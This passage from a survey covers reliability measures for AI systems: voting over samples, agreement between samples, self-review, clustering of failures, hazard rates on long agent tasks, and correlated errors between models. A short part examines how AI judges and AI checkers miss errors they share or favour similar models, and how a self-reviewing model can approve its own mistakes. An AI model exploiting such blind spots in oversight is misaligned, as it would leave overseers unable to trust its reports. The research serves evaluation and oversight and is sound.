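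Voting should help less when a system's wrong answers are alike. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed 25% of the errors both in the four reasoning configurations and in the other four. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points in the reasoning configurations and 3.5 points in the others, because the reasoning configurations had far fewer errors to correct.

Althoubi attributes this to two opposing effects. Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, but it also leaves fewer problems where that matters. When most samples are right, the correct answer wins the vote however the errors are distributed. Within the Qwen3 pairs, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning. These figures overstate how many problems depend on the spread of errors, because they include problems with no correct samples, which voting can't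 solve.

The direct evidence that concentration makes voting worse is limited. On problems where at least one sample but fewer than half were correct, voting chose the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning configurations and 14.4% for the others. There were too few such problems to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to votes from samples that look more trustworthy, using signals such as the length of the answer and the probability of its tokens. Across eight configurations and five benchmarks, none of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement over plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Weighting changed the chosen answer in only 1.5% of cases, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. For the 8B model, a high probability on the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning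 was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

### Concentrated errors and longer reasoning

These results are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning, because the collision index and error-incoherence can rise together. Error-incoherence counts switching between right and wrong answers as variance, while the collision index is calculated only from wrong answers. Suppose a system always fails a four-option question and spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options. Its collision index and its error-incoherence are both 0.33. If it improves until it is right half the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, its collision index rises to 1 and its error-incoherence to 0.5.

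The studies also made different comparisons. Althoubi compared the same model with and without reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared long and short reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) prompted models to keep thinking after they would normally have stopped. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the study attributes the early gains to more varied responses, not better reasoning. Using the same budget for several separate lines of reasoning and taking a vote gave more consistent gains.

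Reasoning may therefore make a model's wrong answers more alike, while unusually long reasoning makes its answers more varied again. None of the three studies tested this by measuring how the collision index changes with length. Althoubi's released records give the answer and length of every sample, so someone could check without running the models again.

### Agreement as evidence of correctness

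Many operators treat agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate course had collected the samples, drawing 50 per question on GPQA Diamond and AIME. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

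The full-size GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement among its samples, but that agreement was the least useful for predicting whether its answers were right. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its overall error rate was 52%, so high agreement was almost no help in identifying correct answers. Agreement was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with an error rate of 28% at the same level of agreement. Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Answers with high agreement were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

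Some of the agreement reflected an option's position, not its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. A count of matching letters can therefore overstate how stable a model's answer is.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how voting over repeated answers affects accuracy on individual questions. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

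Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised total accuracy, because the losses were mostly small and the gains were sometimes large. If a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most ten points. If it gives the right answer 45% of the time and its errors are scattered, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 55 points. Bahuguna's subtitle, "Majority Vote Hurts the Majority", is true if we count questions, but an operator who cares about total accuracy should still use voting. An operator who cares about particular questions has more reason to worry, since voting can make a model consistently fail a hard question that it would otherwise sometimes get right.

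Bahuguna looked for a way to tell which questions to vote on that took little computation, but agreement among samples didn't work. When at least 75% of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama's accuracy was slightly higher, at 30.4%, when fewer than half its samples agreed, although it was close to guessing throughout.

The probability the model gave its answer letter did not help in choosing between sampled answers to the same question. In the typical Qwen sample that disagreed with the most common answer, the model still favored its chosen letter over the next option by at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the model settles on an answer during its reasoning and then writes it down, which would also explain why weighting votes by such signals helps so little.

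These results come from small models on unusually hard questions, but Bahuguna cites similar results for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, and the models answered correctly about nine times in ten. Of the errors, 60% were on questions where the models gave the same answer to at least 80% of the reworded versions.

Agreement is still useful for saving money. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate. Such a rule only has to predict the result of the full vote, and it can do that well even when that result is wrong.

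### A model that checks its own work

Many agents review their own output before anyone else sees it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether a model applies an idea the same way when it writes and when it reviews, which they also call self-consistency. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question, and it contradicts itself if it picks another option.

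They ran 12 tests of this kind on ten models, with 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. Like Cohen's kappa, each score corrects for chance agreement, so 80% agreement on a yes-or-no test becomes 0.6.

They then compared these scores with how often the same models repeated known medical mistakes, which physicians had confirmed. After allowing for accuracy on a medical exam, more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. In their regression, a 0.2 higher consistency score was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. One possible reason is that a model with a faulty standard for a complete answer applies the same standard when it checks that answer.

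The evidence for a general link between consistency and mistakes is weak. The analysis covers 440 combinations of model and concept, but the association comes from differences between only ten models (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). Much of the association also depended on one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig add that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, and a model that approves whatever it reads would look consistent and let mistakes through.

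The study doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe, but it gives buyers a reason not to favor a model just because it rates its own work highly.

### Precision, stability and use

The collision index becomes harder to measure as systems improve, because it needs at least two wrong samples on an item. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B produced two or more wrong samples on only 25 of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Its index on that benchmark rose by 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.29. For an accurate system, an evaluator needs harder items or many more runs.

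The index depends less on accuracy than semantic entropy does, because it ignores correct answers. Accuracy still affects which items it covers, so comparisons between systems should use items that both systems get wrong at least twice, as Althoubi's did.

Reasoning moved the index in the same direction across benchmarks, but the level of the index varied. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B scored 0.19 on AIME and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. Part of that gap comes from the answer format. On a four-option question, two wrong answers match a third of the time even when errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, while wrong answers to open-ended questions may never match. The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks. Olmo 3 32B, another reasoning model, scored well above Qwen3 32B on MATH-500 (0.71 against 0.49) and slightly below it on GPQA Diamond (0.72 against 0.74).

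None of these studies tracked systems in actual use. The medical mistakes in Mancoridis and Hitzig's study come closest to an outside outcome, but they concern a model's agreement with its own reviews, not the similarity of its wrong answers. There is a firmer basis for using the collision index to make one narrow prediction, because the index and the error rate together limit when a vote can succeed.

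The index's value depends on what the system has to decide. If a firm's agent can only approve or refuse a refund, every wrong answer to a given request is the same, so the index is always 1. Voting among repeated answers then helps on requests the agent usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If the agent has to calculate the refund amount, its errors may differ, and the firm can find out by running some past requests several times. If the same wrong amount keeps coming back, more votes won't correct it, and the firm needs a check that doesn't rely on the agent agreeing with itself.

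## Whether failures cluster in certain inputs or moments

Failures can cluster in one kind of input. A refund agent with an error rate of 10%, for example, may get most gift-card refunds wrong and almost everything else right. Failures can also cluster within a task, if one wrong entry in a booking makes further mistakes more likely. A firm could send gift-card refunds to staff, but it would have to stop or restart a task that had begun to go wrong.

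If errors were independent, any difference between the failure rates of gift-card refunds and other requests would be due to chance, and an agent that had just made a mistake would be no more likely than before to make another.

### Measuring clustering across inputs

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between the marks of two items from the same group, such as two questions about the same passage. If the error rate is e and the intraclass correlation is ρ, then

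chance that an item is wrong, given that another in its group is wrong = e + ρ(1 − e)

With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the chance that one member of a group fails, given that another has failed, is 44%, compared with 20% if errors were independent. Adjusted consistency, described earlier, is the same statistic with each item's runs treated as a group.

Clustering makes a test less informative than its size suggests. For groups of m items, the variance of the average score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

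design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a test has 1,000 items in groups of ten, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The test is then about as precise as one with 270 independent items. At 80% accuracy, its standard error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if all 1,000 items were independent. With ten groups of 100 and the same correlation, the test would be only about as precise as one with 33 independent items. The correction matters when an evaluator wants to generalize to new groups, such as passages that aren't in the test.

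Counts of failures over time need a similar check. If failures happen independently at a steady rate, the ratio of the variance of the monthly counts to their mean is 1. Pan and colleagues computed this ratio for self-driving cars in California, using 479 "disengagements" (when a car left autonomous mode) from 2017 to 2019 and allowing for mileage and a trend. The ratio was 3.0 for Pony AI, 2.0 for Waymo and about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling by about 2% a month, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero once the standard error allowed for the extra variation. The ratio doesn't show why failures bunched together, because a change of routes could produce the same result as a fault.

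### Finding groups nobody has labeled

An evaluator can compute an intraclass correlation only if the groups are known. Slice discovery algorithms search for unknown groups, or "slices", on which a model does badly. For an image model, the process works as follows:

1. The developer runs the model on labeled images that it did not see in training and records its errors.
2. A program converts each image into an embedding, with similar images getting similar embeddings.
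3. A clustering algorithm uses both the embeddings and the errors to form groups of similar images with high error rates.
4. A person looks at each group and describes what its images have in common, for example "stop signs in snow".
5. The developer collects new images that fit the description and checks whether the model really does worse on them.

The last step guards against patterns that arise by chance. Suppose errors are independent, the error rate is 20%, and a developer examines 100 groups of 20 images. About three groups will have an error rate of 40% or more. An algorithm that uses the errors to form the groups will find even more of these false patterns.

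Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the groups help people. Fifteen participants looked at groups of photographs from two leading algorithms, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, and at random samples of the model's errors. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where an object detection model might do badly. For each description, the researchers labeled up to 40 matching photographs and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object, counting the description as correct if the gap was large enough.

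Participants were more likely to write a correct description from the algorithms' groups than from random errors, but were still sometimes wrong. Descriptions that fit more of the photographs in a group were not significantly more likely to be correct. For instance, every photograph in a group may show snow even though the model handles most other snowy scenes well. Participants also often described the same group differently. The study is small and covers one model, but it gives developers good reason not to skip the last step.

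### Sorting errors by cause

Errors on very different inputs can have the same cause, such as leaving out part of the requested answer. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used language models to sort wrong answers by cause. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of categories they built with it.

For each wrong answer, a language model receives the question and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against the list, and gives the first major error a short label. A language model then groups the labels into categories, revising them with each new batch of labels, and assigns every error to one category. Repeating the process within a category produces subcategories.

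Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 failures sampled from 83 models and 35 datasets, and ended up with 17 categories. The most common was faulty logic, followed by missing required elements, computation errors, incorrect identification, misread specifications, formatting errors, irrelevant content, counting errors and choosing the wrong option. The rarer ones were incomplete reasoning, factual errors, misuse of tools, wrong names or symbols, unjustified refusals, unit conversion errors, reporting nonexistent errors and failing to detect real ones.

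The categories show that a benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), about 44% of errors were more technical, such as miscalculations or missing elements. The kinds of errors also differed between models. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to faulty logic and Mixtral 8x22B to computation errors.

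Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked their method in several ways. Its categories covered 95.2% of the sampled errors, and on MMLU-Pro it gave a distribution of GPT-4o's errors similar to one that people had compiled by hand. A separate language model, asked to choose between an error's assigned category and a random alternative, picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong, so the result is little evidence that the method can separate similar categories such as faulty logic and incomplete reasoning.

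A list of causes also leaves out how many requests could have failed in each way. If 40% of a refund agent's errors are miscalculations, the agent may be bad at arithmetic, or most requests may involve arithmetic. Slice discovery avoids this problem because its groups can include successes as well as failures, which makes it possible to calculate an error rate for each group.

Recurring failures also need to be compared with what chance would produce. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent whose software stores a lesson after each failure. In a run of 500 tasks with 142 failures, 115 of the failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, judging by embeddings of their descriptions. Chance could easily explain this. If any two descriptions had a 4% chance of counting as similar, about 82% of the failures would have a later match. The 17 failures that each had at least 20 later matches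 are better evidence of clustering, because at the same 4%, even the earliest failure would have only five or six on average.

### A constant risk of failure

For long tasks, the equivalent of independent errors is a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent has not failed yet. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard for every minute that a person would need for the task. If an agent completes tasks of length T half the time, its success rate on tasks of length t is

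success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

If an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. The agent's half-life, T, is the task length it completes 50% of the time. It completes tasks of length 0.32T (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) 80% of the time, and tasks of only about T/70 99% of the time.

Ord compared this model with results from METR, a research organization that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes and an 80% length of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data.

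We would expect a constant hazard if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any of them ended the attempt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small improvements in per-step accuracy then greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has about the same chance of completing 138.

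In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

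The change matters most when tasks must be completed reliably. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, a constant hazard implies that it completes 19-minute tasks 80% of the time and 52-second tasks 99% of the time. With k at 0.6, those task lengths fall to 9 minutes and 3 seconds, respectively. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length at 99% reliability about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows what length of task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

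### Why the falling hazard may be an illusion

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half the tasks of each length have a half-life of 10 minutes and the rest have a half-life of 160 minutes. The agent then succeeds on 36% of 80-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, its success rate on 160-minute tasks would be the square of that, 13%, but it is 25%. The agent fails almost all the hard tasks at both lengths, so the easy ones determine its success rate. Ord raised this possibility in 2025.

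Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with k at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks, each with a constant or even rising hazard. The same is true of METR's curve when it is shallow enough. Fitting such curves to more tasks therefore can't show that the hazard falls within a task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard, meaning the chance of failing at each moment given no failure so far, rises during a task. If the hazard is constant within every task, and difficulty per minute is distributed the same way at every task length, then two runs both succeed on tasks of length t as often as one run succeeds on tasks of length 2t. If the hazard rises during a task, the single-run success rate falls to that level at some length shorter than 2t.

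Zhao applied this idea to two releases of METR's data and found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard. All five leading models in the older release showed a rising hazard. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models did when Zhao used all eligible tasks, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that people had timed.

These results also depend on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done as a short task. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. Qwen3 8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 72% when it had 48. In a further experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists, which added just 144 tokens to the prompt. With gpt-oss-20b,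 an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the chain had 96 steps.

Comparing the two halves of the same runs avoids this assumption. If the hazard did not rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's pilot experiment, the chance of getting all 48 right was about 50 percentage points below that square, so the hazard must have risen on at least some chains. The model made few errors when Zhao presented the later steps as a new task starting from the correct value, so those steps weren't harder in themselves.

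This is good evidence of a rising hazard, though only for two models on artificial tasks. Seeing their own wrong answers can't be the cause, since the hazard is calculated only from runs with no wrong step so far.

### Errors that lead to more errors

When an agent continues after a mistake, the mistake stays in its context, the text the model reads before each new step. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this makes further errors more likely. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns wrong.

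Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when their earlier answers were all correct. They call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way.

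Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The models' context also left out their earlier reasoning, which may have helped them treat each turn separately.

Agents differ from this exercise because their tools usually report errors. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 8B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The model succeeded in 40.1% of the runs that had no failed actions, and in 6.7% of the runs where failed actions and their error messages took up at least 40% of the text. But hard tasks cause both errors and failure, so this gap doesn't show that one error leads to another.

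To isolate the effect, the researchers paused runs partway through and inserted either failed actions or neutral text of the same length. They kept the state of the simulated house and the number of remaining actions the same.

| Turns inserted | Change in success rate after failed actions (points) | After neutral text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One | −4.3 to −4.7 | −0.9 to −2.3 |
| Two | −5.7 to −6.0 | −3.0 to −3.8 |
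| Three | −8.2 to −8.8 | −5.6 to −5.9 |

Failed actions in the agent's context lowered its performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did, and this difference did not grow with the number of failures. The errors themselves therefore hurt performance, but much of the drop comes from the longer context, and the errors' effect is far smaller than the 33-point gap between runs with few and many errors.

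The way software records a failed tool call can also affect whether an agent repeats it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of the error removed 76% of the effect. At temperature zero, the exact repeats disappeared.

Other agents often recover from their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents resolved 725 of them without help. An agent using GPT-5 resolved 33% of its errors on web tasks, while agents using three other models resolved between 46% and 66% of theirs on computer tasks.

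When agents can recover, a single error doesn't always end the task, but the hazard can still be constant. If errors arrive at a steady rate and an agent always has the same chance of fixing them, the errors it fails to fix also arrive at a steady rate. Self-conditioning would make the hazard rise, because errors would become more frequent after the first.

The 2026 evidence supports more than one explanation of failures in long tasks. The hazard can rise before any error has occurred, as in Zhao's experiments, and errors can make later failure more likely, as in Wang and colleagues'. The hazard also depends on what the task requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separated three skills that long runs require. As runs grew longer, errors in recognizing repeated records became more common, errors in handling the current record stayed roughly steady, and the models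 made no counting errors. But when the researchers added irrelevant text before each step, the models miscounted in every run.

### How far to trust measures of clustering

Estimates of the intraclass correlation are fairly precise when there are many groups. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 groups of ten items, and 0.13 with ten such groups. Estimates of the hazard's shape are much less certain, and two curves that fit equally well can give 99% lengths that differ twentyfold.

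Both kinds of measure provide information that accuracy doesn't. Two systems with the same error rate can have intraclass correlations as different as 0 and almost 1, and two agents with the same half-life can have very different success rates on short tasks. The half-life is mostly another way of expressing accuracy on a particular set of tasks.

Neither kind of clustering has proved stable across settings. Different people describe the same slice differently, and self-conditioning can disappear when a model reasons before answering. Prompt length changes the hazard even when the steps are the same. Developers should therefore measure clustering, like outcome consistency, under the conditions in which the system will be used.

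Slice discovery comes closest to predicting failures outside the original test, because Johnson and colleagues checked each description on photographs chosen separately from the group that had suggested it. But those photographs came from a public dataset, not from a system in use. For agents, none of these studies compared the shape of the hazard with failures after deployment. Zhao suggests that benchmarks that already repeat their runs also record whether each run is still correct at a few fixed checkpoints, which would take little extra work. Evaluators could then use tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps to test whether those steps are harder in longer tasks.

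## Whether different systems fail on the same items

A firm can guard against its refund agent's errors by having a second system check each decision, but the check misses any mistake that both systems make. Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical software safer by running several versions of it at once.

### The precedent in software

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer takes the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 will fail together on only one in a million.

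In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with an expected two.

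Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why working separately isn't enough. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. For two programmers chosen at random,

chance that both programs fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If every input makes 1% of programs fail, two programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If a tenth of the inputs each make 10% of programs fail and the rest cause no failures, two programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs, even though no programmer influenced another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended this model to teams with different development methods and showed that using different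 methods makes joint failures less likely.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million further tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking the majority of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it would have cut it to less than one if the failures had been independent.

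### Error consistency

The same question arises for AI systems, and error consistency, the version of Cohen's kappa that Geirhos and colleagues use, is one way to answer it. Suppose two systems both have 90% accuracy and are both wrong on 5% of items. They are then both right on 85%, so their marks match on 90%, compared with 82% for independent systems. The error consistency is therefore

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

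Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image-recognition networks with people on three kinds of altered pictures, including silhouettes and line drawings. The networks' errors matched each other even more closely than people's did. On two of the three kinds, the match between networks and people was little better than chance.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for systems with equal accuracy as the probability that one system copies the other's result on an item, assuming it otherwise answers independently. The two systems in the example behave as if one copied the other on 44% of items, though other processes can produce the same kappa without any copying.

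Kappa can't reach 1 when two systems differ in accuracy. If one has 95% accuracy and the other 70%, they agree most when the weaker system fails on everything the stronger one fails on. Both are then wrong on 5% of items and right on 70%, so they match on 75%. Independent systems with these accuracies would match on 68%, so kappa is at most 0.07/0.32, or 0.22. At that maximum, the weaker system gets no item right that the stronger one gets wrong. A low kappa between systems of unequal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that one can check the other.

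Randomness between runs also lowers kappa. Two copies of system B, which has an 80% chance of success on every item, have a kappa of about 0 despite being identical. The kappa between two systems can usefully be compared with the kappa between two runs of the same system, which on average equals that system's adjusted consistency. GPT-5.5's adjusted consistency on GAIA was 0.46 in the Princeton study, so a kappa of 0.4 between GPT-5.5 and an equally accurate system would be nearly as high as between two runs of GPT-5.5.

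Kappa is also hard to measure precisely. Klein and colleagues ran simulations with a true kappa of 0.5. With 400 items, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide, and it was wider for very accurate or very inaccurate systems. They recommend using at least 1,000 items, with system accuracy of about 75% and no higher than 90%.

Many published comparisons are too imprecise to rank models reliably. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed a 2021 study of 52 vision models and confirmed that people's errors resemble other people's more than they resemble the models'. But each model's uncertainty interval overlapped with its neighbors' in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, the intervals were so wide that any of the top ten models on this measure could have been second.

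### Agreement on the wrong answer

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement because it uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. This is the collision index applied to two systems.

On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both missed. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of their shared errors, although neither company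 has disclosed a connection between them.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. In a regression on the HELM data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added 2 points to the agreement rate on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses all the questions and still distinguishes between wrong answers. It has the same form as kappa, but replaces both kinds of agreement:

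observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. If m varies, the formula uses the average of 1/(m − 1). The expected agreement assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

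Suppose the two systems with 90% accuracy answer four-option questions with complete certainty, and that they give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions and different wrong answers on 2%. The observed agreement is 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.88, and the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813, so the similarity is 0.36.

*Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items both systems get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. The table compares all four measures on the same example.

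| Measure | Items covered | What counts as a match | Score in the example | Score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | all | both right or both wrong | 0.44 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap | at least one system wrong | both wrong | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Agreement when both err | both systems wrong | same wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Goel and colleagues' similarity | all | same answer | 0.36 | 0 |

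The Jaccard overlap isn't corrected for accuracy. Two independent systems with 50% accuracy would also score 0.33, so the measure can make weak systems look alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 current models on commonsense questions containing traps. It reports that the five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. This comparison has a similar problem, because the published matrix gives the raw share of questions that both models failed, which would be higher for weak models even if their errors were independent.

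### Similar judges and similar teachers

Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity matters when one model judges another. Nine models, which were not shown the correct answers, marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions.

Judge models gave higher scores to models more like themselves. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%.

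The correlation between similarity and a judge's scores averaged 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A likely reason for the remaining correlation is that a judge relying on its own knowledge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overrated models less accurate than that model, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

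In the second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, a method called weak-to-strong training, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the smaller models that taught them. They gained more when student and teacher were less similar at the start, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the initial gap in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, so most of it reflects how much more accurate the teacher was.

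Another result gives more direct evidence that students learn something new from a different teacher. The researchers also trained the larger models on the correct answers, then identified the test questions that these models still got wrong but the smaller teachers got right. Students trained by the smaller teachers answered 42.2% of those questions correctly.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. They warn that as models improve and people rely more on AI to find errors, the AI checkers may increasingly miss the same ones. But they had no way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable, so they couldn't test whether similarity itself causes the effects on judging and training.

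### Forecasts and estimates

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looks for shared errors in forecasts. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Across pairs of models, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro likens the models to a single forecaster with some noise.

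That conclusion is too strong, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlated. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters choose probabilities unrelated to each other or to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.09 for the forecasts, so the correlation between the errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.74, even though the forecasts are unrelated. Good forecasters also err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

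Spiro's study has better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A correlation can't reveal this, because it ignores each model's average error.

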